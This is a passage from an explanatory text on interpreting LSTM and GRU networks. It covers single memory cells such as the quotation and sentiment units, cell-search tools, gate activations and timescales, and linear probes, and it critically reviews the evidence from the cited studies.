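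With so many cells to choose from, some will match a pattern by chance. Suppose a passage has eight stretches that alternate between narration and speech, and a coin toss decides a cell's colour in each stretch. Either colour can stand for speech, so the chance of a perfect match is $2 \times (1/2)^8$, or 1 in 128. Among 700 cells, about five or six would match by chance. Real cells do not behave randomly like this, and chance is a poor explanation for a cell that switches exactly at the quotation marks and holds its value for 230 characters in between. Chance is a better explanation for vaguer patterns, especially when the researcher thinks of the rule only after seeing the colours.

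Karpathy and colleagues did not report how often the quotation cell was off inside quotations or on outside them, nor which patterns they looked for but did not find. A stricter test would be to fix the rule in advance and score every cell against it on new text.

### Does one unit hold the sentiment of a review?

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a cell with a more abstract meaning. They trained a single-layer network with 4,096 units (their word for memory cells) on 82 million Amazon product reviews, again to predict the next character. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also rescales the previous hidden state before that state reaches the gates.

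*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* found its sentiment unit with a classifier, not by reading coloured text. The researchers ran labelled reviews through the network, took the tanh of the final cell state and trained a simple classifier to separate positive reviews from negative ones. A penalty on the classifier's weights favoured solutions that used few units, and one unit stood out. On IMDB film reviews, its final values formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

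If two cells held identical copies of the sentiment, either one alone would score as well as both together, so the small gap between the two scores doesn't show that the unit held nearly everything the network retained about sentiment. Radford and colleagues took it as a sign that the unit did, and OpenAI, in *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), likewise wrote that the unit contained "almost all of the sentiment signal".

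Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested the claim using the original network's weights. They trained one classifier on all the units, one on the sentiment unit alone and one on all the units except that one.

| Reviews | All units | Sentiment unit only | All except the sentiment unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.46% | 91.77% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76% | 88.52% | 91.87% |
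| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52% | 84.52% | 86.96% |
| Amazon customer reviews | 91.38% | 88.33% | 90.72% |

Leaving out the sentiment unit lowered the score on IMDB by half a percentage point and slightly improved it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. On the Treebank, Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most did better than the sentiment unit. The sentiment unit predicts sentiment very well, but the other 4,095 units together hold nearly the same information.

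Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. It remained active while the network processed the reviews, so other cells could have received sentiment information from it through the hidden state. Their experiment does not show whether the network itself depends on the unit.

Radford and colleagues intervened in the network by holding the unit at 1 or -1 at every step while it wrote reviews. The reviews were positive when the unit was held at 1. When it was held at -1, they all contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The unit can therefore change the sentiment of the text, although the network might not need it. A later section covers experiments that switch cells off, including cells that track whether a subject is singular or plural.

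Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the network and again found a sentiment unit, but with the opposite sign. An earlier reproduction by Nvidia had also produced a reversed unit. These reversals are not surprising, since the sign of a memory cell is arbitrary.

Another of their experiments suggests that the final memory reflects the end of a review more than the whole. They added the word "Wonderful" to every test sentence from the Treebank, and the accuracy of the classifier using all the units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to guessing. One extra word made little difference to IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, but ten extra words reduced accuracy to 50.30%. Averaging each unit's value over the whole text made the classifier much more robust. These tests did not isolate the sentiment unit, but they are consistent with Radford and colleagues' description of it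 as a running estimate of *local* sentiment.

Newer language models also represent sentiment fairly compactly, but not necessarily in one unit. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* describes a single direction, a weighted combination of many internal numbers, that captures most of the sentiment across a range of models and tasks.

A recent result on single neurons is more encouraging. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described with about as few parts using its neurons as using sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's activity into more interpretable pieces. The result may not apply to an LSTM's memory cells, because they carry their content from step to step and these neurons do not.

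### Searching a corpus for the same pattern

Coloured text shows one cell in one passage at a time. Strobelt and colleagues' tool, LSTMVis, looks for sets of cells that are active together and searches a whole corpus for other places where the same set is active. It can also display hidden states or gates, but its developers found cell states easier to work with.

The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold $\ell$. The program then lists the cells that stay at or above the threshold throughout the phrase:

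$$S_1 = \{\, k : c_{t,k} \ge \ell \ \text{ for every word } t \text{ in the phrase} \,\}$$

Here $c_{t,k}$ is the value of cell $k$ at word $t$. The user can also require the cells to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which leaves only those that switch on when it starts or off when it ends.

The program works out the corresponding set $S_2$ for other stretches of text in the corpus and ranks the stretches by how many cells the two sets share. It breaks ties in favour of the stretch with fewer extra cells. For example, if the phrase activates cells 3, 17 and 42, a stretch that activates only these cells ranks above one that also activates cell 90. Both rank above a stretch that activates only cells 3 and 17. The user sees the best 50 matches and can compare them with annotations such as parts of speech.

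Strobelt and colleagues tried this on an LSTM trained to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches were all noun phrases, although they began with different words. They point out that the tool cannot confirm a hypothesis by itself, so they also computed the set of active cells for every noun phrase and verb phrase in part of the corpus and plotted the sets in two dimensions. The two kinds of phrase formed separate groups, which did not require any single cell to represent "noun phrase".

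The matching rule counts strongly negative values as "off", so the search misses a cell that marks a phrase with -0.9, even though that cell is as informative as one that marks it with 0.9.

### Grouping cells with the words that move them

Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, started from words instead of phrases. Their tool, RNNVis, measures how much each cell changes when the network reads a given word $w$, and averages this over all the places where the word occurs:

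$$\hat{s}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w} \sum_{t \,:\, w_t = w} (c_t - c_{t-1})$$

$N_w$ is the number of occurrences. The results for the whole vocabulary form a table with a row for each word and a column for each cell. A clustering algorithm groups the words and cells at the same time, placing each group of cells with the words that affect it most. RNNVis draws the words as word clouds and the cells as small squares packed into blocks.

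In a two-layer LSTM with 200 cells per layer, also trained on the Penn Treebank, prepositions such as "with" and "for" fell into one group and modal verbs such as "would" and "should" into another, although the network had received no information about parts of speech. Cells 48 and 123 both responded to verbs like "buy" and "sell", but in opposite directions.

Ming and colleagues also found that a typical word changes almost every cell, and that one cell may respond strongly to many words. This is a problem for any method that looks at cells one by one, including coloured text, because a cell can look meaningless when it holds only a small part of something that many cells store together. For this reason, probes, which a later section explains, read many cells at once.

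The groups can still reveal faults in a network. Ming and colleagues examined a 50-cell GRU that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and noticed that obvious negative words such as "worst" and "bad" were missing from the display. The training data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After they balanced the data and retrained the network, the missing words appeared, and test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%.

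Averaging can hide a cell's response, however. In a text with straight quotation marks, a quotation cell might rise by 0.9 at each opening mark and fall by 0.9 at each closing one. Its average change for that character would then be 0, as if it ignored quotation marks. RNNVis can also plot the spread of the changes, which would show the two opposite responses, but the grouping uses only the averages.

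### Testing cells with controlled signals

The methods so far depend on inputs that people can read. In response characterisation, introduced in the previous section, Hasani and colleagues instead took each cell out of the network and fed it simple signals. They switched the signal from 0 to 1 and measured how far the cell's output moved and how long it took to settle. They also fed in a sine wave and recorded the size and frequency of the output wave.

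About half the cells responded to the jump with a rise and the rest with a fall, which Hasani and colleagues interpreted as excitation and inhibition. But flipping a cell's sign reverses its response without changing what the network does. Arbitrary signs would produce a roughly even split, so the direction of a cell's response is weak evidence of its role.

Such a flip does not change the size of the response, and Hasani and colleagues expected cells with large responses to matter most to the network's output. To check this, they removed cells one at a time from 128-cell networks trained on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, forecasting share prices, forecasting carbon dioxide levels and classifying protein structure. In the digit and carbon dioxide networks, removing cells with large responses generally did the most damage. The share-price network had a few influential cells at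 the extremes of the ranking.

Removing any single cell from the protein network made about the same small difference. Hasani and colleagues counted this as a success for their method, arguing that the measurements had rated the cells as equally important. But in their summary figures, the size of the jump response varied almost as much between cells in the protein network as in the digit network, where it helped predict which cells mattered.

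## What do gate activations show?

Two memory cells can hold the same value for different reasons. Suppose both stay at 0.9 throughout a quotation. In one, the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, so the cell keeps the value it stored at the opening quotation mark. In the other, the forget gate is 0.5 and the cell adds 0.45 at every character, so its value is also $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.45 = 0.9$. If the additions stopped, the second cell would lose half its value at the next step. Text coloured by cell value looks the same for both, so the gate activations are needed to tell them apart.

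### The cell state as a weighted sum

Replacing $c_{t-1}$ in the update rule with its own update rule, and so on back to the start, gives the sum from the second section. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, write it with an explicit weight for each past step $j$:

$$c_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j^t \odot g_j, \qquad w_j^t = i_j \odot \prod_{k=j+1}^{t} f_k$$

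The input gate sets the weight with which a candidate value enters the cell, and every later forget gate can only reduce that weight. The output gate does not appear in the formula. It affects the cell's content only through the hidden state, which later gates and candidates depend on.

For the same reason, $g_j$ does not describe the word at step $j$ alone. Levy and colleagues tested how much this matters by training simplified LSTMs on several language tasks. The table shows results for two of these tasks. Perplexity measures how poorly a network predicts the next word (lower is better), and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one (higher is better).

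| Network | Perplexity on the Penn Treebank | BLEU, English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LSTM | 83.9 | 38.19 |
| Candidate depends only on the current word | 80.5 | 37.84 |
| Candidate depends only on the current word, no output gate | 81.6 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates depend only on the current word | 83.3 | 36.98 |
| No gates | 140.9 | 26.52 |

Making the candidate depend only on the current word hardly changed the results, but removing the gates made them much worse. With such a candidate, $w_j^t$ is exactly the weight of word $j$ in the memory. In a standard LSTM, word $j$ can also influence later candidates, so the weight covers only part of its effect. Some attribution methods, covered in a later section, start from this formula.

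Levy and colleagues compare the weights with attention, the mechanism that many newer language models use to combine information from different words. Attention typically gives each word a single weight, and the weights add up to 1. An LSTM gives each word a separate weight in every cell, and that weight can never rise as the network reads later words. Each cell's weights have no fixed total and can add up to as much as the number of steps.

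In a GRU, the update gate controls both how much of the old state to keep and how much new content to write. The weights on the two add up to at most 1, which keeps the state between -1 and 1. *Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* shows how this differs from an LSTM by plotting the values of 50 random cells per layer over 500 recorded utterances. Most LSTM values were close to 0, but some were above 10 or below -10. Most GRU values were close to -1 or 1.

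### How often is a gate open or shut?

In their 2015 study, Karpathy and colleagues also recorded the gates while their networks read test text. They called a gate left-saturated when its value was below 0.1 and right-saturated when it was above 0.9. They plotted each gate as a circle, with the share of time it was right-saturated on the horizontal axis and the share of time it was left-saturated on the vertical axis. A forget gate that is nearly always open appears at the bottom right, and one that is nearly always shut at the top left. A gate that stays at middle values appears near the origin.

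Many forget gates were often above 0.9, and several stayed there almost all the time. Karpathy and colleagues call the cells with these gates "nearly perfect integrators" because they add up their inputs and lose little. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell discarded its past at every step. No output gate was permanently open or shut either.

The gates in the second and third layers were mostly near 0 or 1, but those in the first layer were much more diffuse. Karpathy and colleagues saw this in all their models and could not explain it. In the first layer of a GRU, the update gates were rarely below 0.1 and the reset gates almost never above 0.9. In their version of the GRU, a low update gate preserves the previous state, so this layer seems to make little use of that state.

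In *Towards Binary-Valued Gates for Robust LSTM Training*, Li, He and colleagues (2018) plotted gate values over 10,000 sentence pairs in a network that translates German into English. They looked at the input and forget gates in the first layer of the decoder, the part that writes the translation. The values were widely spread, with many around 0.5. These were again first-layer gates, so the result is compatible with the earlier plots, but it doesn't show how gates in deeper layers of such a network behave.

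They then changed the training to push the input and forget gates towards 0 or 1. If $a$ is the weighted sum that goes into a gate, the usual value is $\sigma(a)$. During training they used

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{a + \log U - \log(1-U)}{\tau}\right)$$

instead, where $U$ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1 and $\tau$ is a constant that they set to 0.9. When $\tau$ is very small, this is almost a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$. A gate that would normally sit at 0.5 becomes unpredictable, and training can reduce the disturbance by moving $a$ far from 0.

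The forget gates of the new network clustered near 0 and 1. In sample sentences, they were low mostly at conjunctions, punctuation marks and clause boundaries. BLEU rose from 31.00 to 31.95 and perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 57.3 to 56.1, both improvements. The standard networks therefore did not need their ambiguous gate values for these tasks. But pushing the output gates to the extremes as well lowered performance.

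The share of time a gate spends in each range also doesn't show when it opens and shuts. *Understanding Memory Modules on Learning Simple Algorithms* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used the same thresholds but plotted saturation at each position of the input. The LSTM controlled an external memory and evaluated expressions such as 8+6\*3/2-4. Averaged over 500 expressions with the same layout, the gate curves peaked at the plus and minus signs, which separate the terms.

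### What the 0.9 threshold hides

If a forget gate has the constant value $f$, a cell keeps the fraction $f^n$ of its content after $n$ steps. The content halves after $\ln 0.5 / \ln f$ steps.

| Forget gate | Steps until half is left | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 90% |

Any gate above 0.9 counts as right-saturated, and all such gates can appear in the same corner of the plot. In a character-level network, one cell in that corner might retain its content for about a word and another for a long paragraph. A cell's position in the plot is therefore not enough to identify it as a nearly perfect integrator.

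A forget gate that is almost always open can still erase the cell's memory by closing once. If the gate is 0.999 for 99 steps and 0.01 for one, the cell keeps only 0.9% of what it held at the start. The forget gate of a cell that tracks quotations should behave this way, with one low value at the closing quotation mark.

### Gates as time constants

Converting a gate value into a retention time, measured in steps, avoids the need for the threshold. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, derive this interpretation of gates from the requirement that a network handle input that arrives faster or slower.

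Suppose a simple recurrent network works well, and then its input slows down so that a new character arrives only every ten steps. To do the same job, the network should change about a tenth as much at each step:

$$h_t = \alpha \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) + (1-\alpha)\, h_{t-1}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. If the input stops, the old content fades over roughly $1/\alpha$, or ten, steps. If the speed of the input varies, $\alpha$ has to vary as well, and the network must work out its value from what it reads. The constant then becomes a gate. In an LSTM, $\alpha$ corresponds to the input gate and $1-\alpha$ to the forget gate, so a forget gate of 0.99 means a memory of about 100 steps.

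Tallec and Ollivier used this to choose the starting values of the gates. For a cell that should remember for about $T$ steps, they set the forget gate's constant to $\ln(T-1)$ and the input gate's constant to $-\ln(T-1)$. With $T = 100$, the forget gate starts near $\sigma(4.6) = 0.99$. They varied $T$ across cells, up to the longest gap they expected in the data. On artificial copying and adding tasks with gaps of hundreds of steps, this worked much better than the standard starting values in nearly every case. On real data, it made little or no difference when short gaps dominated. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) extends the idea to adjusting the time scales of a trained network.

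Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, asked which retention times a language model ought to have. They define a cell's timescale as $T = -1/\ln f$, the number of steps after which 37% of the content is left. Earlier research had found that the statistical link between two words weakens with their distance $t$ roughly as a power law, $t^{-d}$. A single cell forgets exponentially, which is eventually much faster than any power law, but a mixture of cells can approximate one. Mahto and colleagues showed that this happens if the timescales follow an inverse gamma distribution:

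$$P(T) \propto T^{-d-1} e^{-1/T} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \int_0^\infty P(T)\, e^{-t/T}\, dT = (t+1)^{-d}$$

Most cells then have short timescales and a few have very long ones.

One study estimated the timescales of a three-layer LSTM trained on the Penn Treebank from each forget gate's average value. More than 90% were below ten words, the longest were about 150, and an inverse gamma distribution fitted them well. As a control, the researchers trained the same network on artificial text in which each word depended only on the previous word. Its timescales clustered around a single short value, so the spread in the first network came from the language, not the architecture.

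They also fixed the gates' constants so that the second layer had more long-lasting cells than ordinary training produces. Perplexity fell from 61.4 to 59.7. It fell most for words that occurred fewer than 100 times in the training text (from 2,252 to 2,101), and did not improve for the most common words. When they switched off cells in groups of 50, predictions of rare words worsened most with the loss of cells with timescales of 20 to 300 words, and predictions of the most common words worsened most with the loss of the shortest-lived cells. A cell's timescale thus gives a rough idea of which predictions it helps with, but not of what it stores.

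The average forget gate activation overestimates memory in cells that reset. In the example with 99 open steps and one shut step, the average is 0.989, which gives a timescale of 91 steps and implies that 33% of the content survives 100 steps, when only 0.9% does. Averaging $\ln f$ instead gives the right answer, because the fraction that survives is the product of the activations, and the logarithm of that product is the sum of their logarithms.

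More fundamentally, the formula for $T$ ignores information that passes between cells. A cell that forgets quickly may get the same information back from other cells at every step. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring memory without using gate values. They split 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina* at ", and", kept the second part and replaced the first with random passages from elsewhere in the novel. They measured how many words of the shared second part each unit needed before its values in the two versions had converged halfway.

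In the top layer of a 2018 language model, about 70% of the units needed fewer than three words to drop the difference and about 13% needed more than seven, so long memory was rare by this measure too. When the first part ended in a full stop, most units dropped the difference almost at once. Two units that other researchers had linked to agreement between distant subjects and verbs had timescales of only about three words, so a short timescale does not rule out a long-distance role. The second part of each sentence probably often had its own subject, which would replace the stored grammatical number.

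*Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) describes how gates also scale the training signal as it passes back through time, so the network learns at different rates from near and distant inputs. A forget gate's value may therefore reflect what helped during training as well as how long the finished network needs to remember.

Researchers now also measure how long information is retained in language models that store their memory as a matrix, which a later section describes. In *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026), six of a model's 15 memory blocks kept information for one to three tokens (words or pieces of words), and the other nine kept it for five to 322. *DASC* (2026) averages the logarithms of the gate values. It reports that retention times computed from the weights alone ranked memory units in a similar order to the observed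 times, with median correlations between 0.80 and 0.90 in three large models.

*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tests whether a gate near 1 works like a gate of exactly 1. In a model trained to copy long sequences, the half-lives exceeded a billion tokens, and setting the gates to exactly 1 did not change accuracy. In two models with a separate gate for each channel of the memory, 31% and 44% of the channels had half-lives below one token. Setting the gates to 1 reduced accuracy in these models, so they depended on forgetting even though the task was to copy.

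### Do gates follow the sounds of speech?

Researchers can compare gate activations with phoneme boundaries, which are often marked in speech recordings (a phoneme is a distinctive sound of a language). In *Investigating Gated Recurrent Networks for Speech Synthesis*, Wu and King (2016) averaged the activations of the 256 forget gates in an LSTM that generates speech. The average peaked at phoneme boundaries and fell within each phoneme. A high forget gate activation preserves memory, so the cells were not, on average, being cleared for the new sound. As Wu and King acknowledge, the network's input included the boundary positions, so the network did not have to infer them.

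Wang, Chung and Lee (2017), in *Gate Activation Signal Analysis for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, removed this shortcut by training small networks to reproduce sound recordings without any phoneme labels. They averaged the activations of each type of gate over its 32 units and predicted a phoneme boundary wherever the average rose unusually sharply from one moment to the next. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 20 milliseconds of a real boundary. Their score, the R-value, penalises methods that find real boundaries by predicting far too many.

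| Source of the predicted boundaries | R-value |
|---|---|
| GRU update gate | 82.54 |
| Conventional clustering | 81.61 |
| LSTM forget gate | 79.15 |
| GRU reset gate | 78.94 |
| Errors of a two-layer network that predicts the next sound frame | 76.02 |
| LSTM input gate | 70.75 |
| A boundary every 80 milliseconds | 62.17 |
| LSTM output gate | 61.97 |

The forget gate clearly carries information about phoneme boundaries, while the output gate does no better than cutting the recording at regular intervals. But clustering, which uses no gates, scores higher than any of the LSTM's gates. Sound tends to change abruptly between phonemes, so a gate that reacts to any abrupt change would also do well. The experiment does not distinguish such a gate from one that responds specifically to phonemes.

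Averaging over all cells may also make it hard to tell what each type of gate does. *Visual Alignment Constraint for Continuous Sign Language Recognition* (2021) reports that the averages of all three LSTM gates peaked at similar video frames, although the similarity weakened during training. The researchers found this puzzling because the gates are supposed to have different roles. All three gates receive the same inputs, so their averages may partly reflect how striking a frame is.

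*Memory Visualization for Gated Recurrent Neural Networks in Speech Recognition* looks at how gating affects the memory instead. The researchers used t-SNE to reduce each cell state to a point on a plane, then joined the points for successive moments of an utterance. The LSTM's path was smoother than the GRU's, which they took as a sign of longer memory. This is weak evidence because t-SNE does not preserve distances reliably, but a second test supports their conclusion. They inserted a burst of noise into the recording and compared the cell values with those from the clean version. The difference vanished within a few frames in the GRU but lasted almost to the end in some LSTM cells.

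The GRU also recognised speech slightly better, getting 9.32% of words wrong against 9.67% for the LSTM (four layers each). The researchers suspected that a shorter memory helped. When they changed the last LSTM layer to update its cells as the final step, as a GRU does, its path became less smooth and the error fell to 9.10%. This is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the change affected more than the length of the memory.

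### What happens without a gate?

Researchers can also study gates by removing them. In their comparison of LSTM variants, Greff and colleagues fixed one type of gate at 1 in every cell. They trained 200 networks from scratch for each variant and task, with different training settings, and compared the best tenth. Removing the forget gate made results significantly worse on all three tasks (speech, handwriting and music). Removing the input gate or the output gate did so only on speech and handwriting.

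Wu and King ran a similar comparison for speech synthesis and asked 30 people which of two recordings sounded more natural. Listeners chose the standard LSTM 74% of the time and the version without a forget gate 20% of the time. They had no significant preference when the missing gate was the input or the output gate. A version with only a forget gate, whose input gate was always $1 - f_t$, sounded as good as the standard LSTM. The forget gate was important in both studies, but the importance of the input and output gates varied, even between two speech tasks.

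Karpathy and colleagues pointed out that overall scores like these do not show what a gate responds to. The input gate of the hand-set quotation cell from the first section opens only at opening quotation marks, but fixing it at 1 would change almost nothing, because the cell's candidate is 0 everywhere else. Conversely, a forget gate might stay at 0.9 whatever the text, yet fixing it at 1 could let the cell's value grow without limit.

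## How can information spread over many cells be read out?

Colouring a text by the value of one memory cell can miss information that several cells store together. For example, cell A might rise by 0.4 inside a quotation and by another 0.4 inside brackets, while cell B rises by 0.4 inside a quotation but falls by 0.4 inside brackets.

| Place in the text | Cell A | Cell B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
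| Outside both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quotation only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Brackets only | 0.4 | -0.4 | 0 |
| Quotation and brackets | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Neither cell would look like a quotation cell in a coloured text, but their sum is 0.8 inside every quotation and 0 everywhere else. A probe finds such combinations automatically. It is a simple model, separate from the network, that predicts a known quantity from the network's internal state.

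### How to fit a probe

1. Choose a quantity that the network might keep track of, such as whether the text is inside a quotation.
2. Work out the correct value of this quantity at every step of many sequences.
3. Run the trained network on the sequences, without changing its weights, and record its state at every step.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the quantity from the state.
5. Test the model on new sequences.

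The test needs whole new sequences because an LSTM's state often changes little from one step to the next. If a researcher split the time steps at random, near-copies of the same state would end up in both the training and test sets.

For a quantity that is a number, the linear probe is

$$\hat{y}_t = w^\top s_t + b$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded state, usually $h_t$ or $c_t$. The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the values that minimise

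$$\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $y_t$ is the correct value and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. In the example above, a weight of 1.25 for each cell gives exactly 1 inside quotations and 0 outside. For a quantity with several categories, such as parts of speech, the probe computes one such sum per category and converts the sums into probabilities.

The arbitrary order and signs of an LSTM's cells don't affect a probe's score. If a second network is identical except that the sign of one cell is flipped, a probe fitted to it gets the opposite weight for that cell. But a probe fitted to one network will generally fail on another.

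According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting neural networks, probes detect known concepts better than sparse autoencoders do, but they need labelled examples of each concept and can't discover unknown ones.

### Two ways to solve a bracketed sum

In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) used probes to find out how a network does arithmetic. They trained 20 GRUs to solve sums such as (5 - ((2 - 3) + 7)), reading one number, sign or bracket at a time. The numbers ran from -10 to 10, and every operation had its own brackets. Each GRU had only 15 hidden units, and a linear output layer turned its final state into an answer. The training sums contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most GRUs could also solve sums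 of other lengths, up to nine numbers (33 symbols), although their errors grew with length.

The researchers began by inspecting the best GRU by eye. Two units changed sharply whenever the operation on the next number switched from addition to subtraction, but the output layer hardly used one of them. Another unit might have marked the part of the sum that a minus sign applied to. A fourth responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too. The gate statistics showed that a few units kept their old values more often in longer sums. These observations were useful, but the researchers couldn't tell from them how the GRU reached its answers.

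Hupkes and colleagues described two strategies the network might use. In the recursive strategy, the network works out each pair of brackets separately. At an opening bracket it stores the current result and starts again from 0, and at the closing bracket it combines the two results. In the cumulative strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number immediately, so it has to know the combined effect of all the minus signs so far. In the example, two minus signs apply to the 3, so the network should add it.

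| Symbol | Recursive: result in current brackets | Recursive: results set aside | Cumulative: running total | Cumulative: what to do with a number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 | 0 | add |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | add |
| - | 5 | 0 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5 | 5 | subtract |
| ( | 0 | 0, 5, 0 | 5 | subtract |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | subtract |
| - | 2 | 0, 5, 0 | 3 | add |
| 3 | -1 | 0, 5, 0 | 6 | add |
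| ) | -1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| + | -1 | 0, 5 | 6 | subtract |
| 7 | 6 | 0, 5 | -1 | subtract |
| ) | -1 | 0 | -1 | subtract |
| ) | -1 | none | -1 | add |

Both strategies give the right answer, -1, but they require different memory contents on the way. After the 3, the recursive result is -1 and the running total is 6. (Both strategies also have to remember earlier signs, which the table leaves out.)

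The researchers fitted linear probes to predict each strategy's values from the 15 hidden units. Across 5,000 sums of nine numbers, the correlation between the predicted and correct values was 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. The predictions therefore account for 90% and 27% of the variation (the squares of the correlations). Another probe predicted whether to add or subtract, and was at least 98% accurate for sums of up to five numbers and 93% accurate for sums of nine.

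A probe that can read the running total will also predict some of the recursive values, because the two strategies always give the same value at the end of a sum and often do at the start. A correlation of 0.52 therefore does not mean that the GRU partly used the recursive strategy.

The cumulative strategy didn't fit everywhere, either. The probe for the running total was excellent on left-branching sums, such as (((1 - 2) - 3) - 4), but poor on right-branching ones, such as (1 - (2 - (3 - 4))). The strategy would lead one to expect the reverse, because all the closing brackets in a right-branching sum come at the end, so the network never has to go back to an earlier sign. Success on fully left-branching sums doesn't favour either strategy, because the recursive result and the running total are the same at every step. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes from sums with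 mixed branching. The GRU itself also made much larger errors on right-branching sums.

The probe's predictions also changed slightly at every symbol, whereas the true running total changes only at numbers. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy but takes in information more gradually.

### Recovering earlier inputs

Probes can also recover earlier inputs, as in the memory grids by Koppula, Sim and Chin from the second section. They trained a separate decoder $D_{\delta,l}$ for every layer $l$ and every delay $\delta$:

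$$\hat{x}_{t-\delta} = D_{\delta,l}\big(c_t^{(l)}\big)$$

Koppula and colleagues' decoders recovered more from larger networks. When the state grew from 80 to 640 cells, recall of earlier characters improved and perplexity fell by 15%. In language models with four layers, recall declined from the first layer to the last. But in the encoder of a speech recogniser, which turns sound into a form that later layers convert to letters, recall was much better in the last layer than in the first.

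How well a network retained a character had little to do with how well it predicted that character. A GRU trained on Shakespeare was poor at predicting "q" but kept a fairly strong trace of it, while it was good at predicting "y" but kept a weak trace.

These decoders were neural networks with at least about as many weights as the recurrent network itself, rather than simple probes. Their success shows that a trace of the earlier character exists somewhere in the cell state, but not that the LSTM's own gates or output layer could use it. Some of the recall may also be guesswork, since a decoder that can identify only the latest character will often be right to guess that a "t" came before an "h".

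The same problem arises with smoothly changing inputs. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, 2026) fitted linear probes to a 64-cell LSTM that steers a simulated drone between ten moving aircraft. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.86 for the drone's current position. They scored 0.72 to 0.84 for its position and its distance to the nearest aircraft ten steps earlier, and 0.55 to 0.64 for the same two quantities 30 steps earlier.

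The scores fall with time, as they would for a fading memory. But ten steps last only one second, in which the drone flies 1.5 metres in a square 20 metres wide, so a probe that could read only the current position would still predict the earlier one quite well. A network trained without memory provides better evidence that the task needs it. That network succeeded in about 10% of flights with three other aircraft, while the LSTM went on to learn the task with ten.

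### What a robot hand's LSTM stores about a cube

Physical quantities are convenient to probe for because a simulator or an instrument supplies the correct values. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI's robotics team trained an LSTM in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand. The cube's size and mass, the strength of gravity and other conditions varied between runs. The LSTM was not given their values, so it had to adapt to them from experience to handle the cube well.

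The team fitted small neural networks, each with a hidden layer of 64 units, as probes to predict whether each quantity was above or below its average. For the state, they used the sum $h_t + c_t$, which has the same sign as the cell's content, so a closed output gate does not hide that content. They tested the probes on simulated runs with new values.

At the start of a run, the probes did little better than guessing. As the hand moved the cube, their accuracy rose to over 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. A second LSTM, which had learned to turn a plain block, stored more about mass. The researchers suggest this is because it tossed the block, so weight mattered more.

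The low scores at the start serve as a control. The probe could not predict the size until the hand had manipulated the cube, so the information must have arrived during the run. Some of it may come from the fingers' current positions around the cube rather than from memory, and separating the two would require a probe on the current input alone.

Another probe classified cube size into one of eight ranges. Guessing among eight equally likely ranges leaves an uncertainty of 3 bits. The probe's uncertainty fell by about 0.9 bits in less than five seconds and levelled off at about 2 bits, equivalent to four equally likely ranges. The team took this as a sign that the LSTM stores only as much information as it needs. However, they had fitted the probe to states from 4.8 seconds into a run, so it could have missed information that the LSTM later stored in a different form.

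The team also compared four networks that had learned to turn the block in increasingly varied simulations. The accuracy for block size rose with variety, from 68% to 75%, 79% and 83%. More variety seems to have led the networks to store more about their surroundings, but the networks with more varied training had also trained for longer, from under a day for the first to almost two weeks for the third.

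### Has the probe learned the answer itself?

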